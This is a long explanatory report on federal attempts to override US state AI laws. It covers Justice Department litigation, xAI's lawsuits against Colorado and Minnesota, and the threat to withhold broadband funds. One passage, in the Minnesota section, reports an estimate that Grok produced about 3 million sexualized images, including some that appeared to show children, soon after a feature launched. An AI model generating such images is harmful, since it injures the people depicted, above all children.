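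It is hard to find a comparable federal rule for AI. Ropes & Gray noted that the order mentions "existing Federal regulations" without saying which ones, and the order calls for a national standard because none exists. A general federal preference for light regulation is not a rule that a state law can conflict with. Bullock added that companies could already have sued over any costly state law that conflicted with federal rules, and in December 2025 he knew of no such suit against the most prominent state laws. The lack of suits suggests that there was no conflict but doesn't prove it, because neither Colorado's law nor the RAISE Act was in force yet.

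The Justice Department could instead argue that an older statute displaces state AI laws by implication, but Bell identified several obstacles. Courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace states' traditional powers, although they apply this presumption unevenly. They no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes as they once did. They also look for clear authorization from Congress before letting an agency decide a question of great economic or political importance. New rules or policy statements from the FCC and the FTC would face the same obstacles.

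### Whether the federal government can sue

Even with a sound legal theory, a plaintiff challenging a state AI law in federal court needs standing, which means an injury that the court can remedy, and a cause of action, which means a legal right to bring that kind of claim. A company that faces a credible threat of penalties under the law can usually sue the state officials who enforce it. Whether the federal government can sue is less certain. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues' *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025), which the law firm Jenner & Block published the day after Trump signed the order, raised this question.

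The federal government has often sued states. Ropes & Gray listed recent suits over immigration laws in Texas and Iowa, and over a Missouri law that declared federal gun rules invalid. States have no immunity from such suits, and judges have usually accepted that the federal government has an interest in defending its laws. But those suits defended existing federal immigration and gun laws. Without a federal AI standard, judges may examine more closely whether a state AI law injures the federal government.

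The nearest test so far comes from climate policy. In 2025 the Justice Department sued Michigan and Hawaii to stop them from suing fossil fuel companies, arguing in part that the states would be interfering with interstate commerce. On 24 January 2026 a federal court dismissed the Michigan case. It found that the United States lacked standing and had sued too early, before Michigan filed its own case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Michigan*. The Hawaii judge also found no standing and called the government's theories "vague", according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Continues Attempt to Block State-Court Climate Suits with Minnesota Complaint*. Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case for good after the government declined to amend its complaint.

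A suit over an AI law already in force would be less premature, but the government would still have to show an injury. In a case against Vermont, which charges fossil fuel companies for the costs of climate change, the Justice Department claimed loss of federal authority, harm to the general welfare and direct financial loss. An opposing brief published by the environmental group NRDC (2026) argues that the United States has neither standing nor a cause of action. If judges accepted harm to the general welfare as enough, the government could challenge almost any state law it thought bad for the country. Financial loss would be a narrower claim, but in an AI case the government would need evidence that the state law cost it money.

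The Justice Department tried again on 4 May 2026, when it sued Minnesota. In that case, it could cite the Eighth Circuit's drug-price ruling, under which a state law that controls out-of-state commerce can be invalid even if it doesn't discriminate against that commerce. The ruling would also help the department challenge an AI law in Minnesota or another state in the circuit.

Companies have shown standing more easily. In August 2026, a federal court struck down New York's climate law, which resembles Vermont's, in a case with industry plaintiffs. Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* (2026) reported that the court found a credible threat of future injury enough for standing, although New York had not yet demanded any money. The court ruled that federal law preempted the state law and did not decide the commerce clause claim.

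Bell would bar most federal commerce clause suits even if the government could show an injury. He could not recall a Supreme Court case in which the executive branch had brought such a claim, though he had not searched systematically. He would allow suits against states that discriminate against interstate commerce, because the rule against discrimination is well established and Congress has accepted it. He argued that claims under *Pike* are different because they require a judgment about national economic policy, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Judges might also defer to a president's view of the national interest when they would not defer to a company's. A president could then win in court a policy that Congress had refused to enact. States would need a new federal statute to get their powers back, and the president could veto it.

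The weak point in Bell's proposal is that courts would have to treat these suits as "political questions", which the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. That doctrine normally bars every plaintiff from raising an issue, but Bell would bar the federal government and still let companies sue, which he acknowledged was unusual.

The Justice Department can avoid part of the problem by joining a company's lawsuit. It did so in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported that xAI argued, among other things, that the law violated the commerce clause because it applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place. The Justice Department based its case on equal protection instead. Colorado replaced the law in May before a court ruled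 on either suit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people, but raised only a free speech claim. In September a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

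## The Justice Department's lawsuits and Colorado's rewritten law

xAI's suit against Colorado gave the Justice Department its first chance to argue against a state AI law in court, three months after the department had set up a unit for that purpose. Colorado replaced the law before a judge considered the arguments, so they remain untested. In August 2026 the department also took xAI's part against Minnesota, but only by filing a written statement of its views.

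### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026, one day before the order's deadline, in a short memo to all department employees. Much of the memo, the US Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the order. It repeats the order's three grounds for challenging a state law. The last ground, that the law is "otherwise unlawful", is broad enough to cover any constitutional claim, including those the department later made against Colorado.

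The Attorney General or a designee chairs the task force, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. The other members come from the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General and the Solicitor General, and from the Civil Division, which handles much of the government's non-criminal litigation. The Attorney General can add more. The memo does not mention the Civil Rights Division, although its head was later one of the two department officials who spoke publicly about the Colorado case.

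The memo gave the task force no new legal powers, so its lawyers can bring or join only cases that the department already could. The Attorney General set no budget, schedule or first target.

### What Colorado's 2024 law required

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make "consequential decisions" about people, or are a substantial factor in making them, in areas including jobs, housing, loans and education. Developers of these systems and the "deployers" who use them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

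Developers also had to disclose how they had trained a system and what discrimination risks its intended uses might create. Deployers had to run a risk management program, carry out impact assessments, and tell people when a system was involved in a decision about them. Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* reported that government bodies that used AI in such decisions had duties too.

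For example, a bank that bought software to score loan applicants would have been a deployer. It would have had to assess whether the scores unlawfully disadvantaged groups such as women, and tell applicants that it had used software in the decision. The company that made the software would have had to disclose the risks it knew of.

Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the bill when he signed it in May 2024. In a letter to legislators, he wrote that anti-discrimination laws usually prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. He asked them to reconsider that approach before the law took effect. Cooper and colleagues noted that he and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, have also warned that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" makes it harder to build a strong technology sector. Companies objected that the law was burdensome, that its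 key terms were vague, and that it reached business done outside Colorado. xAI later turned several of these objections into legal claims.

Legislators tried to amend the law but could agree only to delay it. In a special session in August 2025, the same month Weiser criticized the law, they moved its effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The session took place almost four months before Trump signed the order.

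### xAI's free speech claims

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, which rest on the First Amendment, the commerce clause, due process and equal protection.

xAI based its First Amendment argument on the idea that building an AI model is an "expressive act", JURIST reported. A developer chooses the training data and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. xAI argued that Colorado's law would force it to change both to fit the state's views on fairness and race, and so to express a message it rejects. It also objected that the law separates "discrimination that Colorado disfavors and discrimination that Colorado favors", in a passage quoted by Fox News.

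xAI relied on two recent Supreme Court decisions. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the justices held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), they wrote that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression.

Both precedents concern material that people read or watch as expression. SB 24-205 applied to systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and states have long regulated those decisions even though employers and lenders announce them in words. The argument would be stronger if the law had governed what Grok tells its users about race in ordinary conversation. xAI could object that it sells a general-purpose model, so retraining it for lenders would change what everyone else sees. But xAI would have to show that reasonable care required retraining, since a lender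 might be able to comply by testing and adjusting its own use of the model.

The duty to disclose risks is a more natural target, because it requires companies to make statements they might not otherwise make. But courts usually give states more room to require factual disclosures. In a similar case, xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. Cooper and colleagues reported that a federal district court refused to suspend the law and that the case was before the Ninth Circuit by late April 2026.

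### How the Justice Department joined the case

On 24 April, fifteen days after xAI sued, the Justice Department asked to intervene, which means to join the lawsuit as a party. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, called this the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law.

The department relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the federal government an unconditional right to intervene in an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is "of general public importance". The Acting Attorney General had done so, and xAI's complaint included an equal protection claim. Colorado did not object. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico therefore had to grant the request, which he did the same day. In a short order, he addressed the certificate and the timing, and left the strength of the department's arguments for later.

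This route also eased the standing problem that had defeated the department's climate suits against Michigan and Hawaii. xAI, a company the law would regulate, was already in court, so the department did not have to begin by proving its own injury. But the act gives this right only in equal protection cases. That may be why the department left out the order's main legal theory, the dormant commerce clause, even though xAI had raised it.

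It is unclear whether the task force was behind the intervention. Neither the Justice Department's announcement nor its complaint mentions the task force. Cooper and colleagues thought the filing "could well be a product" of the order, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg called it consistent with the administration's broader stance on state AI laws. The department quoted Brett Shumate, head of its Civil Division, who echoed the order's complaint about laws that make models "produce false results". It also quoted Harmeet Dhillon, head of its Civil Rights Division, who called laws like Colorado's an effort to "infect" products with "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

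### Whether preventing unequal results forces companies to discriminate

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. Judges almost always strike down a state law that sorts people by race, unless the state shows it has a compelling reason and no less discriminatory way to achieve its aim. They apply a somewhat less strict test to laws that sort people by sex.

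The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law would lead companies to sort people by race and sex, although it did not tell anyone to, because it covered disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a rule applied to everyone produces worse results for one group. According to the complaint, as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, deployers must monitor how their systems perform in practice, assess the risk of unlawful differences, and correct them, all without a court finding anything illegal. Differences between groups will "inevitably" appear, and a deployer that fears liability will adjust its system until they disappear, so "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". On this view, the state has pressured private companies into treating people differently by race and sex, which it could not lawfully do itself.

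Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50 of every 100 male applicants and 35 of every 100 female ones. The employer could equalize the rates by adding points to every woman's score, the kind of response the department feared. Or the employer might find that the tool lowers scores for gaps in work history, even though such gaps do not predict job performance. Ignoring the gaps for all applicants would help more women without scoring anyone by sex. It would probably also make the tool more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law forces models to give false results.

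Colorado's best answer is that the law asked for the second kind of fix. It required reasonable care, not equal results. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "unlawful" differences, so a gap that an employer could justify under existing discrimination law would not have counted. Adding points by race or sex would usually violate existing discrimination law. The department might reply that an employer who drops a factor because of its effect on women is still acting on the basis of sex. Courts have generally been more tolerant of dropping a factor than of adding points. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling for a Virginia school board that had changed a selective school's admissions rules, partly to get a more diverse class, without considering any applicant's race.

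The department's theory would also threaten much older laws. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), federal employment law has held employers liable for tests that exclude more Black applicants than white ones and have no business justification. Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991. If liability for disparate impact forces employers to discriminate, the federal rule has the same defect as Colorado's.

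Some judges may accept that consequence. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for a group of mostly white firefighters after New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because few Black candidates had scored well. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection. The Court has not decided that question, and the Colorado case could have given it an opportunity to do so.

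The department could also distinguish Colorado's law from the federal one. An employer usually faces a federal claim after a particular practice has harmed someone, and can then defend that practice. Colorado's law would have required every deployer to look for risks in advance and to keep looking. A cautious company might overcorrect, since it could never be sure that a remaining gap was lawful. This argument is the department's most persuasive, but it depends on how companies would have behaved under a law that had not taken effect. A court asked to strike down such a law in full would normally require proof that it was unconstitutional in nearly all its applications, and the hiring example is an application that seems harmless.

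### Whether the exemption for diversity efforts permits discrimination

The department also objected to an exemption in SB 24-205. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out AI systems used only for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" in order to promote diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department argued that this allowed companies to discriminate on purpose, provided they favored the groups the state wanted to help. An employer whose software screened out Black applicants could face a penalty, while one that used software to favor them could claim the exemption. The department reasoned that if the state may not choose between racial groups, it may not write a law that penalizes discrimination against some and excuses discrimination in favor of others.

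The exemption covers only systems whose "sole purpose" is expanding a pool, which means finding more people to apply, for example by showing a job advertisement to students at a historically Black college. A system that also chooses among the applicants would not qualify. In its announcement, the Justice Department described the clause as a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms designed to advance 'diversity'" and did not mention this limit.

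The exemption in Colorado's AI statute also did not excuse companies from other laws. A company that rejected white applicants because of their race would still have violated federal employment law. States often regulate part of a problem and leave the rest to existing law. The department would reply that the statute's text based the exemption on race and sex. Since the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, judges have had more reason to be suspicious of such distinctions.

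Even a win on this point might not have achieved much, because a judge who found the exemption unconstitutional could have removed that clause and left the rest of the law in force. xAI and other developers would then have had the same duties but could no longer have used the exemption as a defense.

### The pause in enforcement

Weiser did not defend the law in court that spring. On the afternoon the Justice Department intervened, he and xAI jointly asked the court to halt the case and enforcement of the law. Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, stressed that Weiser had agreed to the halt himself, without a judge's order. The Justice Department filed its own version of the request, which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted on 27 April.

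Chung's order, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces it, bars Colorado's attorney general from even opening an investigation into certain violations of SB 24-205, or of any law passed in the same legislative session to amend or replace it. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado finishes writing the regulations that implement whichever law survives.

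Cooper and colleagues described Weiser as promising not to enforce the law against xAI. The court order's wording isn't limited to xAI, so other companies could argue that it protects them too. The state may also never be able to punish conduct that occurs during the pause, even after the pause ends. Chung granted the order because the parties agreed to it and a pause would save them money. He did not find that the law was likely to be unconstitutional.

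### SB 26-189 and the reasons for the rewrite

Polis signed the replacement law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repealed SB 24-205, the statute that both complaints challenged, before Colorado had enforced any part of it. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed law for banning algorithmic discrimination.

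The timing makes xAI's lawsuit look decisive. When the company sued, no legislator had introduced a bill in the 2026 session to amend the law, according to its complaint. Polis signed the new law 35 days after xAI sued and 20 days after the Justice Department intervened. Cooper and colleagues had suggested in late April that the case might spur another attempt to amend or delay the law.

But Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the law for much longer than that. Polis had objected to its focus on results in 2024, and Weiser had criticized it in August 2025, when legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. Their session ended in May, so they had to act that spring or let the law take effect. The lawyers in the case expected them to act, so Chung's order already provided for a replacement.

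The pause meant that from 27 April companies no longer risked penalties on 30 June, so legislators could have waited for a ruling. They instead finished the rewrite within weeks, which is further evidence that Colorado had its own reasons for it. The lawsuit probably added urgency and helped those who wanted the old law gone, but it did not start the revision. Crediting the Justice Department in particular would require evidence that legislators changed the bill in the 20 days after it intervened, or voted differently because it did. The executive order deserves even less credit, since xAI had sued before the department acted and had its own business reasons for suing.

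The case remains open but inactive. By mid-November 2026 xAI had not asked for a preliminary injunction or amended its complaint to challenge the new law, and the only activity on the docket since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October. Courts usually dismiss challenges to repealed laws as moot, so xAI and the Justice Department will probably have to rewrite their complaints or drop them. Chung's order, issued in the dispute over the old law, also prevents the attorney general from enforcing the new one, SB 26-189, until the court rules on an injunction or changes the arrangement. The new law could therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 with nobody able to enforce it.

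### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

Minnesota's leaders wanted to keep the state's ban on "nudification," which applies to website operators, software developers and others who let users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image that shows an intimate body part not shown in the original. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

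Only one of the 198 legislators who voted on Minnesota's AI nudification ban opposed it, according to the state Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The office cited an estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, in 11 days after xAI launched a new image-editing feature.

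xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and argued that it was an overbroad restriction on speech. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, the day before a hearing in the case. In such a statement the government gives a court its views on someone else's lawsuit without joining it. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the ban, but argued that it reaches further than federal law, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. It also warned that a patchwork of state AI rules could hold back the industry, Gizmodo reported.

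A state law is not invalid just because it goes further than federal law. Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) reported that the statement compares Minnesota's ban with federal laws against the same kind of harm. xAI's suit raised only a free speech claim, but the comparison could still help that claim. If narrower federal laws deal with the problem, a judge might conclude that Minnesota has restricted more speech than it needs to.

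The filing is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's assurance, when Trump signed the order, that the administration was not "pushing back" on children's safety. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has defended the state's ban as a measure against child pornography and revenge pornography, according to Mealey's. The administration could say that the ban is not a child-safety law, since it also protects adults.

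Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban on 4 September, largely because xAI had delayed suing. He wrote that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" against an "undisputed harm". Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department as well. The defeat was limited, because the department had not asked for an injunction and Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, as AI Challenge Watch noted.

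xAI did better on appeal. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit temporarily blocked the ban, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The block lasts while the appeal continues. Judges normally consider a challenger's chance of winning before they grant that kind of relief, so the decision is a good sign for xAI. But the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, and nobody outside the court can tell whether the federal statement made any difference.

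### Three ways to oppose a state law in court

The Justice Department took a different role in each of xAI's two cases. It did not sue a state itself in either one, although that was the action the order most clearly threatened.

| Action | The department's role | What it can obtain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suing a state | Plaintiff, which must show its own injury and a right to sue | A court order against the state's law or action | The climate suits against Michigan and Hawaii |
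| Intervening in a private suit | A party alongside the company | The same kind of order, and a right to appeal | Colorado, April 2026 |
| Filing a statement of interest | An outside adviser to the court | Nothing directly; the judge may ignore it | Minnesota, August 2026 |

An intervention is much closer to a lawsuit than a statement of interest is. In Colorado, the department filed its own complaint and asked for an order against the law. But it still depended on xAI to some extent, because if the company dropped its case, the department would probably have to show its own injury to continue.

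The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that the administration had not carried out its threat to take states to court over their AI laws. The Justice Department had intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado two months earlier, but the report is accurate if the threat means a suit that the federal government starts. The department also never publicly described its part in the case as the task force's work.

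In a memo dated 13 October, Todd Blanche, by then Attorney General, merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). The name follows a September order in which Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The department announced the new group on 5 November and said it would pursue foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or companies that use AI for fraud. The group will also set the department's priorities for prosecuting AI crimes.

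The old task force's lawyers may continue to challenge state AI laws as part of the new group. One of the group's two leaders is Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose office held the vice chair of the old task force. But the leaders now have to divide their attention between challenges to state laws and criminal cases, and the department has not disclosed how many people will work on either.

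## The list of burdensome state laws and the threat to broadband money

The order also threatens to cut states off from federal money, which could change what legislatures do without any court ruling. Bullock considered this threat the part of the order most likely to affect state AI laws, because a state might drop a bill that would have survived in court.

The threat to broadband money depends on the Commerce Department's list of onerous state AI laws and NTIA's notice denying BEAD's non-deployment funds to states with laws on that list. Both were due on 11 March 2026, but by early December there was no sign of either, and no state was known to have lost broadband money over an AI law.

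### The missing list

Before the deadline, lawyers did not know which laws Commerce would name besides Colorado's AI Act. Morrison Foerster (2025) was unsure whether the list would include newer laws such as California's SB 243 or New York's law on AI companions.

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that agencies had not completed or publicly announced three items due on 11 March, including the Commerce list. In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, wrote that only the Justice Department had met the March deadline. In September, reporters covering BEAD still described the choice of ineligible states as pending. Commerce is unlikely to have published the list unnoticed since then, because publication would also trigger the deadline for the FCC's proceeding.

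The delay may suit the administration. In May, Colorado repealed the law that was the most obvious candidate for the list. Naming laws in Texas or Utah would anger Republican allies, and naming only laws in Democratic-led states would look partisan. A published list would also make it easier for states to sue, since they could point to a specific decision against them. These are possible motives, but the delay could also be because the department is busy and working slowly.

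The effect on legislators is hard to predict. Without a list, they can't be sure which AI bills Commerce would consider onerous, so a cautious legislature might avoid more bills than Commerce would have named. But each missed deadline makes the threat less believable, and Axios reported growing doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through.

### Where the $21 billion came from

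Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law, and in June 2023 NTIA divided most of the money among 56 states and territories. The statute guarantees each state at least $100 million and distributes most of the rest based on how many homes and businesses lack adequate internet service. States that had money left after paying for construction could spend it on related purposes. StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* lists job training, telehealth, cybersecurity and digital literacy among the uses originally allowed.

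In June 2025, the Trump administration changed the program through NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice*, which required states to hold a new round of bidding. The new round favored the cheapest projects and dropped the earlier preference for fiber-optic cable, which helped satellite and wireless companies compete. According to TIA's *Understanding the New BEAD Rules*, the notice also withdrew NTIA's approval of all uses other than construction, and NTIA promised new guidance later.

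The restructuring therefore left states with much more unspent money and no permission to spend it. NTIA's *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (February 2026) estimated the savings at $21 billion, about half the program. Democrats in Congress countered that the new rules favored Starlink, the satellite service owned by Trump's ally Elon Musk, and raised costs for the people who got connected.

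The broadband money gave the administration convenient leverage over states. Congress had already appropriated it, so the administration did not need a new law like the one Cruz sought in 2025. States had been planning around it for two years. NTIA could refuse permission to spend the rest without taking back money that states were already spending.

### NTIA's guidance in 2026

On 6 March, five days before the deadline, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, postponed the guidance on leftover funds. In her statement (NTIA, 2026), she said the agency needed time to review 188 written comments and suggestions from three public sessions. She did not mention AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the delay also covered which states would be ineligible.

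At a House hearing on 30 June, Roth gave a new date for the guidance, "this summer". Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked whether states with AI laws would lose money. Roth answered that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship" but that NTIA had made "no final decision" on the notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). She added that the result would "comply with the law". Matsui replied that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

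NTIA's 3 September notice dealt only with construction. States may use some of the leftover money to connect places that the first round missed, such as those a company had wrongly reported serving. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) sets out the schedule. States get up to 97 days to settle which locations qualify and 90 days to hold the bidding, and NTIA then has 90 days to approve the results, so the whole process could take about nine months.

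The new round will use only part of the money. NTIA will cap each state's spending based on its number of newly eligible locations and the average cost per location in its approved plan. The Advanced Communications Law & Policy Institute at New York Law School first estimated that $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion could be available for about 1.1 million locations. It later calculated about $5.3 billion if the round covers the same kinds of locations as the first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*. Those estimates would leave roughly $12 billion to $16 billion for other purposes. NTIA's internal count was only about 477,000 locations, which would probably leave more.

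The September notice does not appear to exclude states with AI laws. NTIA said it would send a list of locations to every state's broadband office, and Broadband Breakfast reported that later guidance would have to identify the states that could not use the remaining money. The next day, NTIA said this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

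Both Republicans and Democrats objected to the wait. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported on 30 September that senators led by Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, had urged Commerce in a letter to release the guidance. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, also signed it. A week later, the construction round was also behind schedule. *NTIA Still Finalizing Eligible Locations for New BEAD Round* (Neenan, 2026) reported that NTIA was still deciding which locations were eligible because it was waiting for new coverage data from the FCC.

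If NTIA waits to see what the new round costs before it allows other uses, most legislatures could finish their 2027 sessions without knowing whether an AI law would cost them any money. NTIA has withheld non-deployment money from every state, including those without AI laws, so a legislature that dropped an AI bill in 2026 to protect its share has not received any of that money.

### California's grant and its conditions

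California did not lose its main BEAD grant over its AI laws, which include SB 53 and SB 243. At the June hearing, Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, found it suspicious that California and Illinois, two strongly Democratic states, were the last ones waiting for NTIA to approve their construction plans. Roth denied holding California to a different standard, and NTIA approved both plans in August.

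The grant did come with conditions on other state laws. Under terms that NTIA updated in November 2025, before Trump signed the AI order, a state that takes BEAD money must stop enforcing net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all websites and apps equally, and any rules that affect the price of broadband. Johnson (2026) reported in *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband* that advocates wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to delay signing and consider a lawsuit, because California has the country's strongest net neutrality law.

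California accepted the $1.4 billion in early November 2026 without agreeing to give up its laws. It was the last state to take its BEAD money, according to Johnson's (2026) *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. The state's utilities commission wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. Two days later, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the administration gave those concerns little weight.

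If NTIA tries to take the money back, a court may have to decide whether the agency can use BEAD to suspend state laws. A win for NTIA would not settle whether it can do so with AI laws. Net neutrality and price rules govern the internet service that BEAD pays for, so the agency can argue that they affect the program directly. That argument would be harder to make about a law on chatbots or hiring software.

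### What Nebraska would be risking

Nebraska has $340 million in BEAD money remaining, according to a press release from Senator Deb Fischer's office. Fischer, a Republican, wants the state to be able to spend some of it on precision agriculture, in which farmers use sensors and location data to decide, for example, where to put fertilizer. The $340 million comes to about $170 for each of Nebraska's two million residents, while the whole $21 billion comes to a little over $60 per American.

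Suppose Nebraska's legislature considers a bill that would require chatbot companies to publish plans for protecting children. The law would cost the state almost nothing to run, but if it passed and Commerce put it on the list, the order would make Nebraska ineligible for all its non-deployment funds. The penalty does not depend on how many companies the law covers or how much it costs them.

The bill puts less than $340 million at risk. Nebraska may spend some of the money in the new construction round, which so far has no AI condition. NTIA might never release the rest, even to states without AI laws. Commerce might not list the bill, and a court might stop NTIA from withholding the money.

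A legislator could roughly estimate the risk. If there were a one-in-five chance that Commerce would list the law, and an even chance that the listing would then cost the state $340 million it would otherwise have received, the expected loss would be a tenth of that, or $34 million. These odds are invented, but they show why a doubtful threat can still matter, since few legislators would knowingly pay $34 million for a modest disclosure law.

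Nebraska could limit the risk by passing the bill and repealing it if Commerce listed it. That would work only if repeal restored the state's eligibility and NTIA had not already given out the money. The state could be at risk even without passing new bills, since Commerce could list an existing law, such as Nebraska's 2025 limit on health insurers' use of algorithms.

### Why rural states are more exposed

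Because Congress based BEAD's formula largely on how many places lack service, sparsely populated states tend to receive more money per resident. They also have smaller budgets, which makes the money harder to replace. Bullock said of both the 2025 moratorium and the order that California and New York can better afford to lose the money.

He also expected politics to widen the difference. Leaders of strongly Democratic states can gain support by fighting Trump over a popular AI law, even if their states lose some federal money. Republican governors and legislators have more reason to avoid a conflict with a president of their own party. The threat could therefore have the most influence in Republican-led states, although their AI laws worry the administration least.

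California's behavior only partly supports this argument. The state did not turn down its $1.4 billion, which will help connect about 270,000 people. Unlike a smaller state, it could accept the money, dispute the conditions and easily afford a long lawsuit if NTIA responded. A smaller state could try the same approach but would find it harder to pay for unfinished projects while a court decided.

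Rural states have some protection because their senators are mostly Republicans whom the administration needs. Fischer, Collins and Jerry Moran of Kansas asked NTIA in March for the extra construction round it announced six months later, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Fischer had also urged Roth in December 2025 to preserve states' ability to use non-deployment funds. If NTIA denied money to Nebraska or Kansas over an AI law, it would have to answer to the senators who have pressed hardest for the money's release.

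### Whether NTIA can withhold the money

Bullock concluded in December 2025 that it was unclear whether NTIA could legally deny states BEAD funds over their AI laws, but that states would have at least a decent chance of stopping it in court. Their basic argument is that Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not let NTIA withhold a state's share to pursue an unrelated policy, and that the order cannot give NTIA that power.

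The order tries to connect broadband funding to state AI laws by claiming that a patchwork of such laws "threatens to undermine BEAD-funded deployments". Bullock found this hard to take seriously. A law that makes AI companies publish safety plans does not make it harder to lay cable in a rural county. NTIA could answer that BEAD is also meant to support what people do online, and that AI services need fast networks. That answer shows that AI companies benefit from broadband, but NTIA would need to show that state AI laws harm broadband.

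States could also rely on the Constitution's Spending Clause, which lets Congress attach conditions to grants within limits. The conditions must be clear when a state accepts the money, must relate to the purpose of the grant, and must not be so harsh that the state has no real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. That condition was closely related to road safety, and Congress had written it into a statute. The AI condition is not closely related to the purpose of the broadband grants, and Congress did not write it into a statute.

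Coercion would be harder for states to prove. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their funding for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, if they refused to expand it. That funding made up more than a tenth of an average state's budget every year, while leftover BEAD funds are a one-time sum and a much smaller share of any state's spending. The states' better arguments are that AI laws have little to do with broadband and that nobody told them about the condition when they joined BEAD.

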